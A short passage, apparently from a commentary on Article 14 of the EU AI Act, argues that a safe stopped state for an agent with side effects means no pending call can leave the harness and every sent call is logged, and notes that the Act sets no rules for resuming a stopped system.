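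The Act doesn't define a safe state. For an agent whose actions have side effects, a safe state should mean at least that no waiting call can leave the harness and that every call already sent has an entry in the action record. An agent that halted one second after sending a refund, with no record of it, would not be safe to resume.

Article 14 contains no rule about resuming, so it doesn't specify who may restart a system, what they must check first or whether releasing the stop may itself restart it. Its wording alone wouldn't rule out a stop button that sends the refund as soon as it is released, although the Act's separate duty to manage risks might.
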